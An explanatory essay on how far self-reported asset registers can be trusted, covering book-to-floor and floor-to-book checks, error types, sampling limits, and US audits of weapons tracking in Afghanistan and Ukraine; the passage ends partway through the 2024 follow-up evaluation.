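# How far self-reported asset inventories in compliance registers can be relied on

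## What a self-reported register contains

A compliance register is a central database in which an authority records who holds which regulated items. Governments keep such registers for military small arms, radioactive sources and other goods that are dangerous or easy to divert, and policymakers have begun to discuss one for the specialised chips that train and run AI models. In a self-reported register, holders such as army units, hospitals or companies submit the entries, and the authority compiles them without counting the items itself. Each entry is a declared holding, meaning an item or quantity that the holder says it has, whether or not anyone has checked. How far an outsider can rely on an entry depends on how it got into the database and how it can be wrong.

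### From the factory to the central database

The American rules on radioactive sources set out the life of a record in unusual detail. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) runs the National Source Tracking System, a register of the more dangerous sealed sources (capsules of radioactive material). Under the rule in the Federal Register (2006), the manufacturer must give each tracked source a unique serial number. This number links a database entry to one particular object, so the register can hold more than quantities.

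From then on, the licensees (organisations licensed to hold the material) do the reporting. The current regulation, eCFR's *Reports of transactions involving nationally tracked sources*, requires them to report each manufacture, transfer, receipt, disassembly or disposal of a source by the close of the next business day. The manufacturer supplies the model, serial number, material, initial strength and date. When a source changes hands, the sender reports the recipient's name, licence number and address along with the shipping date, and the recipient files its own report naming the sender. Because both parties report the transfer, the authority can notice if one report is missing. For most of the rest of the time a source is on record, the authority has only one party's account.

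A loss is harder to capture than any of these because it produces no paperwork of its own. It enters the record only after someone looks for the item and fails to find it. The Defense Logistics Agency manages supplies for the US military, and its *Definitions and Terms* (2017) calls the resulting entry a physical inventory adjustment, which corrects the book balance to match what is in storage. Until someone makes that adjustment, the lost item stays on the books as a normal holding.

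Licensees must also correct a mistake within five business days of discovering it. Every January they compare their actual stock with their data in the system, file any missing reports, and confirm by the end of the month that the data are correct. The regulation calls this a reconciliation. In the stricter sense, reconciliation means comparing a register with a record that someone else made for another purpose, and explaining the differences. The January check is useful but does not meet that definition, because the same licensee makes the entries, compares them with its own stock and certifies the result, so the yearly confirmation is also self-reported.

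Many central registers merge component records, each of which is the inventory of one subordinate holder, such as a military unit or a subsidiary. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Small Arms / Light Weapons Registry Management* (2026), the user manual for the US military's weapons registry, describes four levels: the registry as a whole, the agency (the Air Force, for instance), the account where the weapon is physically kept, and the weapon itself with its history. Entries arrive automatically from other parts of the same property system, arrive as electronic transactions from outside systems, or are typed in by hand.

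The software rejects future dates, account codes that are not exactly six letters or digits, and combinations of stock number and serial number that the registry already holds. These checks stop many typing errors. But they compare an entry only with a format or with other entries, not with the weapon itself, so a well-formed record of a rifle that does not exist would pass.

Merging can also introduce delay. The Defense Logistics Agency's *MILSTRAP Small Arms Serial Number Registration and Reporting* contains a diagram of an older version of the American process, in which the component registries updated the central one through a monthly overlay. The central record could so lag by weeks even if everyone did their work on time.

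### Existence and completeness

Auditors check a register for two separate properties, existence and completeness. Existence means that each recorded item is real, matches its description and is in its recorded location. Completeness means that the register includes every item it should.

The Department of Defense's *Commanders Audit Readiness Checklist* tells units to run two tests. In the first, they take a sample of assets from the property book and verify that the assets exist. In the second, they take a sample of physical assets and make sure that the books include them. Auditors call the first test book-to-floor, the term used in the U.S. Army's *Build readiness through auditing success*, and the second floor-to-book.

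A register can pass one test and fail the other. If an inspector checks only the items on the list, a unit with 200 undeclared rifles in a second shed can still score perfectly on existence. Working from the shelves instead would miss a rifle that somebody sold last year but that is still listed, because the inspector sees only what is still there.

*Afghan National Security Forces* (2014), a report by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), describes two checks of a handwritten rifle list at a police garrison in Kabul. Auditors picked ten Kalashnikov rifles from the list and found all ten in the storage container. They then picked ten rifles from the container and found only five on the list. The commander had said that the list was partial, and ten rifles each way are far too few to estimate an error rate. But the first check alone would not have revealed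 that any rifles were missing from the list.

Some organisations routinely check in both directions. The Defense Logistics Agency's *GE Inventory Requirements and Procedures* calls for half as many floor-to-book checks as book-to-floor checks at each scheduled inventory. That ratio may suit a cooperative office checking its own equipment, but it suits a regulator less well if the main worry is undeclared stock. Floor-to-book checks also cover only the areas that the holder opens.

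### Five kinds of error

The simplest error is an item that is recorded but absent. Carmen Malone, a deputy assistant inspector general for audit at the US Department of Defense, described this in Federal News Network's *DoD audit uncovers tens of millions of dollars in unaccounted-for spare parts* (2019). Her auditors would ask for a list of some asset, with quantities and locations, and then go and look. Sometimes the listed items did not exist. At other times the site had more than its staff thought, so items were present but unrecorded. The five rifles in the Kabul container are another example of this.

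An item can also be present and recorded but wrongly identified. SIGAR examined OVERLORD, the database in which American staff in Afghanistan logged arriving weapons, and found the serial number DX2383 recorded for two different weapons. At least one weapon in such a pair may have no usable record, since nobody can look it up by its own number.

Other records were once correct but are now out of date. According to Federal News Network, military property books still listed entire facilities as active years after they had come down. These facilities also count as recorded but absent, but because the cause is an outdated record, someone should look for a missing disposal report before investigating theft. A later SIGAR audit found that the American command in Afghanistan had not consistently updated and reconciled its entries in a second weapons database, which limited its ability to detect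 missing or misused weapons.

The last kind is the item counted twice. In OVERLORD, 24,520 serial numbers appeared two or three times, and in the Security Cooperation Information Portal (SCIP), which tracked shipments from the United States, 22,806 did. Officials reviewed the SCIP entries and by March 2014 had reduced the repeats to 6,004. They could not simply delete the rest, because a repeated serial number may mean one weapon with two records or two weapons that share a number. The paperwork showed that two different weapons with the serial number 178203 were in Afghanistan. Double counting also happens during physical counts in warehouses. According to GAO's *Executive Guide* (2002), a manual on physical counts from the audit office of the US Congress, an item that moves during a count may be counted in both places or in neither.

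These errors push a register's total in different directions.

| Kind of error | Register's total against the true holding | What brings it to light |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded but absent | Too high | Book-to-floor check |
| Present but unrecorded | Too low | Floor-to-book check |
| Wrongly identified | Usually right | Either check, if the inspector reads the serial number |
| Out of date | Too high, too low or right | Visit to the recorded location; transfer and disposal papers |
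| Counted twice | Too high | Search for repeated serial numbers, then a look at the items |

### When the totals agree

Some errors raise the total and others lower it, so they can cancel out and leave the total correct. Suppose a register lists 1,000 items and an inspector counts 1,000 on site, but 40 of the recorded items are missing and 40 of the items on site are unrecorded. Then 960 records match a real object, and the other 40, or 4%, are false.

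Agreement between the register's total and the inspector's count is weak evidence that the register is accurate. If *M* is the number of matching records, *A* the number of recorded but absent items and *U* the number of present but unrecorded items, the register's total is *M + A* and the count is *M + U*. The difference between them is *A − U*, so equal totals show only that *A* equals *U*. The total and the count could be the same whether *A* and *U* are both 0, 40 or 400.

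GAO studied how seven large companies, including Boeing and FedEx, count their stock, and the measures they used give different results for this register. Net adjustment adds the corrections with their signs, so here it is −40 + 40 = 0. Gross adjustment ignores the signs and gives 80. The record accuracy rate divides the accurate records by the records checked, which gives 960 out of 1,000, or 96%. Six of the sites in the study had set accuracy goals of between 95% and 98%, so this register would meet some of those goals and fall short of others. One site also expected net adjustments to stay within 2% of the value of the items counted. If all the items are worth the same, the net adjustment here is zero, so the register would meet that goal despite its 40 inaccurate records.

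A roughly correct total may be good enough for a warehouse full of spark plugs, but not for weapons, because forty of them are in unknown locations and nobody is answerable for forty others.

An inspector can detect the swap of one item for another of the same type only by comparing serial numbers one by one, so the register must contain them. At the Afghan army's central depot, SIGAR found a property book that gave only a total for each type of weapon. Counting the weapons against that book could not have revealed a swapped rifle.

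### Honest error, neglect and deceit

A false entry can have different causes that look identical in the register. Forty missing rifles might be due to a transfer that a clerk misfiled, a storeroom that nobody has counted for years, or a sale on the black market.

IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), the international auditing standard on fraud, distinguishes fraud from error by whether the underlying action was intentional. It cautions that procedures that detect error may not detect fraud, and that auditors run a greater risk of missing fraud by management than fraud by employees, because managers can often manipulate the records and override the controls. The standard covers financial statements for accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, but the point about management applies with some force to self-reported registers, where the holder's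 management is responsible for the records by design.

Honest errors tend to leave traces, such as a blank date, a repeated number or a shipment with no matching receipt, because nobody is trying to hide them. Automatic checks and comparison with other records find many of these errors. Learning their causes also helps. Four of the sites that GAO studied gave each discrepancy a code for its cause, such as a wrong location or a shipping error, and used the pattern of causes to fix their processes.

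Neglect falls between the other two. The person knows the procedure and skips it, without necessarily meaning to mislead anyone about a particular item. GAO's *Financial Management* reports that auditors saw counters at Defense Logistics Agency depots look up the expected quantity before and during the count, which the agency's instructions forbade. One discrepancy worth $1.3 million would have gone unnoticed if the auditors had not asked the staff to count the items physically. This kind of neglect is hard to detect from the records, since a figure copied from the database will always agree with the database. The usual remedy is a blind count, in which the counter does not know the recorded quantity, with a second person to check that the work took place.

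Detecting deceit requires stronger evidence than detecting mistakes. Someone who falsifies a record can make the other records they control agree with it, so consistency among the holder's own papers is weak evidence against fraud. Useful evidence comes from records the holder does not control, such as a supplier's sales ledger, or from an inspection of items chosen by the inspector. A clean result from a check designed to catch typing errors barely changes the likelihood of fraud.

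The distinction also affects what happens after an error is discovered. Under its enforcement policy, the NRC treats a wilful violation very differently from one that a licensee identifies in good faith. Such a policy makes practical sense because a register depends on holders reporting their own mistakes, and they will report fewer if every correction looks like an admission of wrongdoing.

### Why regulators rely on holders

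Self-reporting takes little time. PolicyRisk's *Government Asks*, a summary of an NRC notice, gives an estimated burden of 2,181 hours a year for 17,825 source-tracking reports from 977 respondents, or a little over seven minutes per report. If two inspectors instead spent one eight-hour day with each respondent, a single round would take 15,632 hours excluding travel, about seven times as long, and would describe each site on only one day.

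Inspectors also need the holder's permission to enter. At the Afghan army's central depot, staff allowed SIGAR to test the inventory in one of two storage yards. When the auditors returned three days later, staff let them look at the weapons in the second yard but not write down serial numbers. A holder that restricts inspectors in this way may still be willing to report its inventory on a form.

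The holder usually knows better than anyone else where its assets are. Before their visits, the same auditors asked for a list of what each site should contain. American officials told them that neither of the two American databases gave the current location of individual weapons, and that only the Afghan inventory system or property books could. The auditors therefore had to get the lists from the organisations whose record-keeping they had come to test.

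## How unverified records come to look like oversight

A published total looks the same whether inspectors counted the items or a clerk copied last year's figure. Anyone relying on a register should therefore trace where its entries came from before using the total. The US government's list of its own buildings is a useful example because auditors have described each stage of the process. Agencies also have little reason to hide an office block, so the list shows how errors can arise without deceit.

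### From filed forms to a claim of control

The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages property for the American government, keeps this list in a database of over 280,000 buildings. GAO's *Federal Real Property* (2026) describes the yearly cycle. Agencies submit their data by mid-December, and the software checks for missing fields. GSA then flags odd entries, such as a large jump in operating costs, and tests whether each set of coordinates falls on dry land in the reported country and state. By the end of January, every agency sends a letter certifying that it followed the procedure and describing how accurate its data are. GSA publishes the merged data in July, and no step in the cycle requires its staff to see a building.

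At the end of the cycle, GSA knows that the agencies filed, that the fields contain plausible values and that someone signed a letter. Its officials told GAO that 99% of civilian assets had "mappable" locations in fiscal year 2024, or 95% with military assets included. Mappable locations can be wrong, but a reader could easily take these figures to mean that nearly all of them were right. GAO compared the coordinates of domestic buildings with their ZIP codes (American postcodes). About 59% matched, 19% were close enough to be possibly right, 20% were probably wrong and GAO could not assess the other 2%. In the five worst cases, the coordinates were more than 2,200 miles from the ZIP code.

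Merging component records also hides who checked what. Suppose a sergeant in one unit checks the armoury's rifles against a list of serial numbers every month, while a clerk in another unit resubmits last year's spreadsheet. Each unit reports 500 rifles, and the central register shows 1,000. Unless the register records who saw each rifle and when, nobody at the centre can tell which 500 rifles were checked. Registers can lack even simpler fields. The American database for sensitive weapons sent to Ukraine does not show whether an inventory was initial or annual, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (2024).

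Once the individual checks are out of sight, the filing rate is the easiest thing left to report. In early 2026 a parliamentarian asked the British government how accurate the information at Companies House, the UK's register of companies, had become. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied with three measures: how many companies had filed their confirmation statements, what share of directors and controlling owners had verified their identities, and how many companies the registrar had corrected or removed (Parallel Parliament, *Companies House*, 2026). She added that further measures were in development. Identity checks are real evidence, but only about identities. The filing measure is much weaker, since a company with a false address that files on time counts as compliant. Corrections can rise because there are more errors or because staff are looking harder.

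Users tend to assume that records are checked more than they are. Until recently, Companies House accepted complete forms in good faith, and its website carried a disclaimer that it did not verify them. Faye Lipson, a researcher at the consumer organisation Which?, reported in *Getting Companies House in order* that 29% of the more than 1,400 Which? members surveyed at that time wrongly believed that the registrar checked directors' identity documents.

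In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Michael Power (2019), an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, offers a theory of how records acquire this authority. People first produce "primary traces", which are simplified, standardised records such as checklist entries, and organisations then add these up into accounts of their performance. Through repetition, people come to take the accounts as facts about the world, a quality Power calls facticity. He argues that this has little to do with accuracy. Staff may know how much a figure leaves out and still treat it as fact, because they have to produce it, discuss it and answer for it.

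The theory fits the registers above, but it gives no estimate of how often false assurance arises. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) discusses criticism that his earlier work drew heavily on Britain and tended to select cases where the effect had already occurred.

### Why the usual checks miss it

Like the format checks in the US military's weapons registry, GSA's validation rules cannot detect false entries that are plausible. If an agency gave coordinates in Houston for a building in El Paso, around 670 miles away, GSA's location test would pass them because both cities are in Texas.

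Efforts to make data easier to validate can make errors harder to find. In 2020 GAO found that 67% of the street addresses in the public part of the property database were incomplete or incorrectly formatted. GSA responded by making coordinates the main record of location, partly because software can test them against a valid range, and made addresses optional. The share of buildings with an address then fell from 29% to about 15%. This dealt with the formatting problem but removed nearly half of the addresses that could be compared with the coordinates. GSA has a tool that measures the distance between the two, but it cannot work without an address. It is better for a register to keep some fields that can be checked against each other, even if they are untidy.

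Such comparisons mostly catch carelessness, since a dishonest holder can make its own records agree. Even GAO's 59% measures consistency, not how many buildings someone visited.

Certification has a similar weakness. Federal agencies must certify the quality of their data on government contracts every year, and from 2017 to 2022 the 24 largest reported an average accuracy of 97.68%. GAO's *Federal Spending Transparency* found that for fiscal year 2023 only 36 of 70 agencies confirmed that they had completed the required quality report, although those 36 handled over 99% of the money. GAO also studied the procedures of five high-spending agencies and found that one had not designed a statistically valid sample. These findings don't prove that the earlier average was wrong, but the reliability of such a figure depends on the sampling behind it, which the certificate's reader rarely sees.

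Another common check is to compare the central register with the component records, but this is circular if the register came from those same records. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) shows the value and limits of such a comparison. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence collects figures from over 100 agencies on how they vet people for access to secrets. GAO recalculated 305 of these figures from seven agencies' case files and found 118 inaccurate and 73 incomplete. But it also warned that if an agency had carried out 25 investigations and its case files showed only 10, the method would not reveal the error, because the reported figure would also be 10.

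Comparing a register with its own sources can reveal copying and arithmetic errors, including large ones. FedScoop's *Agency AI inventories not comprehensive, accurate, GAO reports* describes a merged government list that showed 33 uses of AI at NASA, when GAO counted 375 that the agency had made public. But the comparison gives the regulator almost no evidence about whether the original entries were true.

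Suppose that 10% of entries are false, and that 99% of both true and false entries match the component record. After a match, the chance that an entry is false is still 10%. Suppose also that 95% of true entries, but only 20% of false ones, match a supplier's sales ledger, which the holder cannot alter. After a match with the ledger, the chance that an entry is false falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.855), or about 2.3%.

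Independent mistakes partly cancel out in a large register. If 100 holders of equal size each miscount by around 5%, some too high and some too low, the total will typically be off by about 0.5%, because the percentage error in the total shrinks with the square root of the number of holders. But if all 100 follow an instruction that leads them to omit 5% of their stock, the total will be 5% too low, and adding more holders who follow it will not reduce the error.

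GAO analysed figures on how long clearance vetting took, and 86% were inaccurate, mostly because the calculation method departed from the official guidance. The method affected the measured times for 95% of clearances across the government, and much of the data Congress and the public received for 2020 to 2024 understated the delays. Agreement among many component records is therefore weak evidence of their accuracy if they share a form, a formula or a software supplier.

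### What 15,000 checks can support

In a hypothetical register of 100,000 records, independent inspectors have checked 15,000, so the verified share is 15%. They found 600 of those 15,000 wrong, or 4%. Whether the error rate for the whole register is also about 4% depends on how the inspectors picked the records they checked.

If the checked records were drawn at random from the full register, the unchecked ones should resemble them. About 4% of the register, or 4,000 records, would then be wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3.7% to 4.3%.

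If the inspectors chose records for convenience, perhaps at sites near their office or with holders who answered the phone, the data contain no information about the other 85,000. The register could then contain anywhere from 600 wrong records (0.6%), if all of those are right, to 85,600 (85.6%), if all of them are wrong. In general, if *v* is the verified share and *e* the error rate among checked records, the true rate lies between *v × e* and *v × e + (1 − v)*. The width of that range depends only on the unchecked share, *1 − v*, so checking another 15,000 records chosen for convenience would still leave it 70 percentage points wide. A random sample of just 1,000 records with 40 errors would narrow it to between about 2.8% and 5.2%.

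Hardly anyone would believe that every unchecked record is wrong, but any narrower range depends on an assumption about those records, which the regulator should state. If unchecked records are wrong three times as often as checked ones, 10.8% of the register is wrong. If inspectors checked where they expected problems and only 1% of the unchecked records are wrong, the figure is about 1.5%.

Such differences occur within one organisation. When GAO traced Air Force equipment held by contractors, it verified all 187 records it tested from two property systems. In another system, it could not locate about a third of the items it sampled. An auditor who tested only the first two systems and assumed the third was equally reliable would have been badly wrong.

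Even the random sample's 4% figure is accurate only if inspectors noticed every error they came across, and it excludes items missing from the list.

### Questions to ask about any register

The percentage of errors found is hard to interpret without knowing how the checks came about. Data specialists call the documented origin of a piece of data its provenance, and a regulator can establish most of it with a few questions.

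- Who entered the record, and from what? A clerk may have typed it while holding the item, copied it from a delivery note or carried it forward from last year. Auditors can follow a total back to its source document, which is the purpose of an audit trail. As Power points out, though, that document is itself a simplified description, so following the trail to its end still does not amount to seeing the item.
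- Who last saw the item? The answer should be a person, along with whom that person works for. An official who signs a certificate for 10,000 items has probably not seen them.
- When did they see it? The date of the last edit is a poor substitute, since resubmitting an old record can produce a new date. GSA's property data are already 6 to 18 months old when the public version appears.
- How did that person come to do the check, and who picked the items? GSA's system now includes a "third-party" review every three years, but each agency selects its own reviewer, who can be a contractor or another office in the same agency. That may be adequate for buildings. It would be less so for a company with something to hide.
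- What happens to discrepancies? Agencies usually have six months to look into the entries that GSA flags, and they make corrections in the following year's submission. GSA officials said that they had no means of rewarding good data or penalising bad data. In the contract database, three of the five agencies that GAO studied had not adequately developed or documented their corrective actions.

The reported error rate also depends on whether it is calculated before or after corrections. If inspectors find that 600 of the records they check, or 4%, are wrong and the holder fixes them all, someone could truthfully report that 100% of verified records are correct. The 4% is the useful figure, because nobody has corrected the other 85,000 records. If the staff who run a register cannot say who last saw an item, its record should count as unverified.

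### What to publish beside the total

A regulator can prevent much of the misunderstanding by publishing, next to the total, the verified share, the age of the checks and the error they found. Assuming a random sample and using illustrative dates, the entry for the register above might look like this.

| Published item | Example |
|---|---|
| Total records | 100,000 |
| Independently checked in the past 12 months | 15,000 (verified share 15%) |
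| Method of selection | Random draw by the regulator from the full register |
| Age of the checks | Median 5 months, oldest 12 months |
| Error found, before corrections | 600 records (4%) |
| Estimated error in the whole register | 3.7% to 4.3% |

If the selection was not random, the last line should read "0.6% to 85.6%" or give a narrower range and the assumption behind it. The regulator should also report the verified share for each holder. An overall share of 15% could mean that inspectors checked 15% of each holder's records, or that they checked all the records of some small, cooperative holders and none of the largest holder's.

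Companies House publishes quarterly figures on how many people have met its identity verification requirements, so readers can see how far that check has got. Its six performance targets for 2026 to 2027 are less informative, because none of them is an error rate. One requires at least 225,000 actions against abuse of the register. According to Companies House's *Then and now* (2025), staff queried and removed false or misleading information affecting 100,400 companies in the year to March 2025, but that figure doesn't show how many false entries remain. Checking a few thousand randomly chosen entries each year would give an estimate.

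In Britain, one of the registrar's legal objectives is to make sure that its records do not create a false or misleading impression among the public (Companies House, 2024). A total on its own can create such an impression even if every form arrived on time.

### The case for an unverified register

An unverified register can still be useful, and a regulator that cannot yet afford inspections may be right to start with one, because inspectors will need a list to sample from. GAO could find the mismatched buildings only because agencies had filed both coordinates and ZIP codes in the register.

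Even a poor list gives investigators somewhere to begin. World Nuclear News' *NRC rapped over gun accounting* describes an unannounced audit of 48 guns belonging to the NRC, which also runs the source-tracking register. The records placed 17 of the guns at headquarters, but auditors found only two of those there, and 13 serial numbers were wrong. The auditors eventually accounted for all 48. The records were bad evidence of where the guns were, but they gave the auditors particular guns to ask about. The case also shows that a wrong record does not necessarily mean a missing weapon.

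A filed record also commits the holder to a statement that later evidence can contradict. Elemental CoSec's *Companies House Reform* (2020) notes that submitting false information to Companies House was a criminal offence even when nobody verified identities. How well this deters people depends on the penalty and the chance of being caught, but without a filing there would be no false statement to prosecute.

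If the register is public, other people can find errors too. Lipson reports 10,387 applications in 2021–22 to change a company's disputed registered address, often a home with no connection to the company. A weapons register would benefit much less, because outsiders normally cannot read it.

Unverified data can also have economic value. The UK government's *Corporate transparency and register reform white paper impact assessment* estimated that a 5% improvement in the quality of company data would offset the reforms' entire cost to business. That estimate makes sense only if people were already getting a good deal of use from the data despite its errors.

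These are good reasons to collect declarations, but they depend on someone following up the declarations. A false declaration can also send investigators to the wrong place. The US Department of Homeland Security relied on unverified self-reports to identify high-risk chemical plants, according to *Thousands of chemical facilities incorrectly reported data about toxic release threats*. GAO estimated that 2,700 of the 6,400 facilities with some threat of a toxic release had misreported the nearby areas that could be vulnerable. An inspector who used those reports to decide which plants to visit first could have visited some of the most dangerous ones last.

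## What audits of weapons registers found

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, American officials have tried to track sensitive weapons by serial number while Ukrainian soldiers carried them to the front and fired them. The inspector general of the US Department of Defense has examined the resulting register several times. Counts were overdue for most of the weapons in the register in mid-2023, and for about one in eight a year later. Between those dates, Ukraine began to report its own stock in detail, so the case is a good test of what self-reporting adds to a register.

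### Monitoring sensitive weapons in Ukraine

The American programme, enhanced end-use monitoring, covers weapons that contain sensitive technology, are particularly easy to divert or could have serious consequences in the wrong hands. In Ukraine these include Javelin anti-tank missiles, Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, the reusable launchers for both, larger air-to-air missiles, small attack drones and night vision devices. In peacetime, American embassy staff must count every item by serial number within 90 days of its arrival and once a year after that. The results go into SCIP, the database in which auditors had earlier found thousands of repeated serial numbers for weapons in Afghanistan.

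The war disrupted this arrangement almost at once. Most American staff left Kyiv in mid-February 2022, and the US military command for Europe suspended the counts. One official resumed a few counts in safer areas around May. In July the embassy's defence office moved more people to the transit hubs in Poland, where they could count weapons before handing them over. From December 2022, new rules also let the Ukrainian forces count their own stock and report the results if a visit would endanger American staff.

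On 2 June 2023, counts were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of monitored weapons, or 59% by value. By number, 60% of the items were overdue, down from 87% on 10 February.

The DoD Office of Inspector General used two samples to check the records behind these totals. Its staff looked up each sampled item in the database and compared the entry with barcode-scanner records and with lists of serial numbers from the American armed services. They did not count weapons in Ukraine themselves. The evaluation could therefore show whether a count had taken place and been entered in the database, but not whether the count was accurate.

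One sample contained 174 items of all types that staff had added to the database between October 2022 and early February 2023. American staff had counted 47 of them at the hubs outside Ukraine and 15 inside the country. Ukrainian personnel had counted another 73, and nobody had counted the remaining 39.

Of these 174 items, 78% had been through an inventory, but the verified share drops to 62 items, or 36%, without the Ukrainian counts. Even the lower figure overstates how much was verified in Ukraine, because it includes counts made at a Polish hub before Ukraine had the weapons. Those counts are good evidence of what the United States delivered, but they provide no evidence of what happened next. Independent staff had seen only 15 of the 174 items, or 9%, in Ukraine.

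The other sample contained 129 launchers from before October 2022, when barcode scanners came into use. The inspector general chose launchers because they are reusable, so most should still have existed, whereas Ukrainian troops had probably fired many of the missiles. American staff had counted 8 of the 129 and Ukrainian personnel had counted none, leaving 121 (94%) uncounted.

That 94% is probably too high for launchers in general. According to a footnote, the sample was drawn only from launchers whose inventory date was blank or earlier than October 2022, which excluded any counted since then.

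The inspector general blamed the missed counts mainly on a lack of staff and restrictions on their movement. In March 2023, the embassy's defence office had one American employee and three locally hired staff at the hubs, some of which were a drive apart. Inside Ukraine, an official aimed for about two counting trips a month. Ukrainian personnel had ten scanners, all at logistics sites, and weapons often left for the front within days of arriving. The items counted were therefore mostly those that happened to pass through a depot.

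### Overdue, missing and diverted

An item is overdue if the register shows no count of it within the required time. It is missing if someone has looked for it and failed to find it, and diverted if it has gone to a user or been used for a purpose that the supplier did not approve. Readers can easily mistake a figure of $1 billion in overdue weapons for $1 billion in missing weapons.

An overdue item is not necessarily missing or diverted. If a soldier fired a Javelin missile in April 2022 and nobody reported its serial number, the missile could still be on the overdue list a year later. A diverted item can also have an up-to-date record. If staff count a launcher on 10 January and someone steals it the next day, it does not become overdue until the following January.

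The overdue rate also leaves out weapons that were never entered in the database. The software starts the 90 days when staff create an item's record, not when the item arrives. If they enter a weapon a year late, it goes uncounted for that year without becoming overdue. Delays in recording new arrivals could therefore lower the overdue rate, whether or not anyone intended this.

The inspector general's evaluation did not cover whether anyone had diverted weapons. Criminal investigators in the same office were looking into allegations separately. The inspector general wrote only that high overdue rates may go with poor accountability, which may increase the risk of theft or diversion.

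The chief of the embassy's defence office wrote that there was no evidence to date of any illicit transfer of the monitored weapons. This offers limited reassurance, because most of the weapons were at the front, where his staff could not travel and so were unlikely to see any diversion.

Defense Department officials also objected to the inspector general's standard. The acting head of policy argued that completely accurate, real-time inventories were not feasible in a war, and that the government could reasonably conclude that Ukraine was complying with its obligations. The agency in charge of the database attributed the late entries to the volume of work rather than a faulty process. The inspector general replied that the December 2022 rules already allowed for hostile conditions.

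The officials' point about the front line was reasonable, since nobody should risk an inspector's life to read a serial number. But many of the database errors were made in offices and were unrelated to the fighting.

### Errors in the database

The armed services were supposed to send serial numbers before shipping the weapons. In the sample of 174 items, staff had created 144 of the records (83%) after the weapon's transfer to Ukraine, usually a few days to four weeks later. The other 30 records had no transfer date. The office responsible for the air-to-air missiles had sent no serial numbers because its staff did not know they had to.

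Some delays were much longer. In March 2022 the Army emailed a list of serial numbers that included Stinger launchers, and the database staff overlooked the email until May 2023. Partly as a result, more than half of the Stinger launchers in Ukraine were absent from the database in February 2023. The authority that ran the register was at fault for the missing entries, since the Army had the right numbers. A simple comparison with the Army's shipping list would have revealed the gap.

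Some completed counts were also missing from the database. For 14 of the 174 items, the scanner records contained a count that the database did not. In February 2023, embassy officials knew of thousands of Ukrainian counts that had yet to be entered. By June, the delay had fallen to about two days. Some of the apparent improvement in the first half of 2023 may therefore have come from staff clearing this backlog, though the inspector general did not estimate how much.

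The software also gave 73 of the 174 items (42%) the wrong date for their next count. For example, Ukrainian personnel counted eight air-to-air missiles on the same day in December 2022, but the software scheduled the next count for December 2023 for five of them and March 2024 for the other three. Outside the sample, evaluators found due dates in 1970 and 2043.

GAO had reported a related fault in 2019, when it looked at American equipment in Lebanon. The software scheduled an item's next inspection without using the date of its last one. The agency in charge planned to fix this by September 2023.

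These dates determine which items are overdue, so the list may have wrongly included some weapons and omitted others. The inspector general concluded that the department could not rely on the software for accurate overdue rates. The 59% figure is therefore also unreliable, and could be too high or too low.

The database also listed thousands of missiles as active after they had been fired. Ukraine had been reporting how many missiles its troops fired but not the serial numbers, so the individual records couldn't be closed and then became overdue.

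Loss reports included serial numbers but came late. Between October 2022 and mid-February 2023, Ukraine filed five reports covering 44 lost or destroyed night vision devices. The sales agreements allowed 30 days for a written report, but the reports took about 246 days on average. One device destroyed in March 2022 appeared in a report dated January 2023.

The war explains part of this, but a 2020 evaluation by the same office had already found inaccurate data on the number, location and condition of night vision devices in Ukraine. Late loss reports were a cause then too, as were serial-number stickers that wore away or fell off during use. An inspector who can't read a device's serial number can't match it to its record, even during a physical check.

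### How the overdue share fell

A second evaluation, DoD OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024), reports a large improvement. As of 31 May 2024, the monitored weapons were worth $2.61 billion, and 12% of the items, worth $200 million, were overdue.

The overdue items made up 12% of the total by number but only about 8% by value ($200 million out of $2.61 billion), because they were cheaper than average. One of the air-to-air missiles costs about $514,000, as much as 32 night vision devices, so counting one missile lowers the overdue value as much as counting 32 devices. But price is a poor guide to how dangerous an item is. A Stinger launcher costs only about $14,000, yet a Stinger missile fired from the shoulder is of little use without one.

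Some of the fall in the overdue share came from new deliveries, which increased the total value. If the whole $1.005 billion had stayed overdue and staff had counted everything new on time, the overdue share by value would still have dropped from 59% to about 39%. Getting it down to 8% required clearing at least $800 million of overdue items.

Staff can clear an item from the overdue list by recording a new count or by recording that the item is gone. According to the follow-up, Ukraine's quarterly self-reports helped with both. The reports gave the embassy information on thousands of additional weapons. They also listed the serial numbers of weapons that Ukrainian forces had fired or lost, or that had been destroyed, and American staff marked these as inactive and removed them from the overdue list.

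A single report could fill many gaps in the register. After staff entered data from the Ukrainian report for the first quarter of 2024, the number of missiles without any inventory information fell by 80% for Javelins and 22% for Stingers. About half of the weapons listed in the report as fired, lost or destroyed had been used or lost before November 2023, so some of the new data described events from before that quarter.

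The fall in the overdue rate is therefore good evidence that the register had become more complete and up to date, but weaker evidence that the weapons were where they should be. Suppose 1,000 missiles are overdue and the holder reports, with nobody independent inspecting any of them, that it has fired 800, still has 150 and cannot account for 50. The number overdue drops to 50, and it would drop to the same number if the holder's soldiers had sold 10 of the 800 missiles reported as fired.

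False write-offs matter more than most other errors because people stop looking for an item once it is registered as gone. Embassy staff found 421 items that Ukraine had reported as fired, lost or destroyed and later listed as on hand. These look more like honest mistakes than concealment, since a thief has little reason to list a stolen weapon as on hand again. But staff noticed them only because Ukraine's later reports contradicted its earlier ones, and would have missed false reports that were consistent.

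There are also reasons to take the Ukrainian reports seriously. According to the chief of the embassy's defence office, from May 2023 they gave when and where the army had accepted each weapon, the receipt number for its transfer to a unit, and reference numbers for any loss report or internal investigation. An auditor can use these references to ask for the papers, which is impossible with a bare total, but the papers all belong to the holder.

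The reports also listed serial numbers that the American database lacked, including those of night vision devices that the United States had supplied. A holder trying to conceal weapons would hardly have volunteered these, so deliberate under-reporting of those items is very unlikely, although the holder could still have concealed others.

Other improvements did not depend on Ukraine's own reporting. The armed services had begun to send more serial numbers before shipment. Evaluators sampled 173 items that reached Ukraine between April 2023 and February 2024, of which 141 had come directly from the United States. Staff had entered 137 of these (97%) in the database within 45 days of transfer, and 100 within a week. In April 2024 the evaluators also visited the hub in Poland, where they saw that soldiers had now been trained on which weapons to count. In Ukraine they accompanied embassy staff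 to one logistics site.

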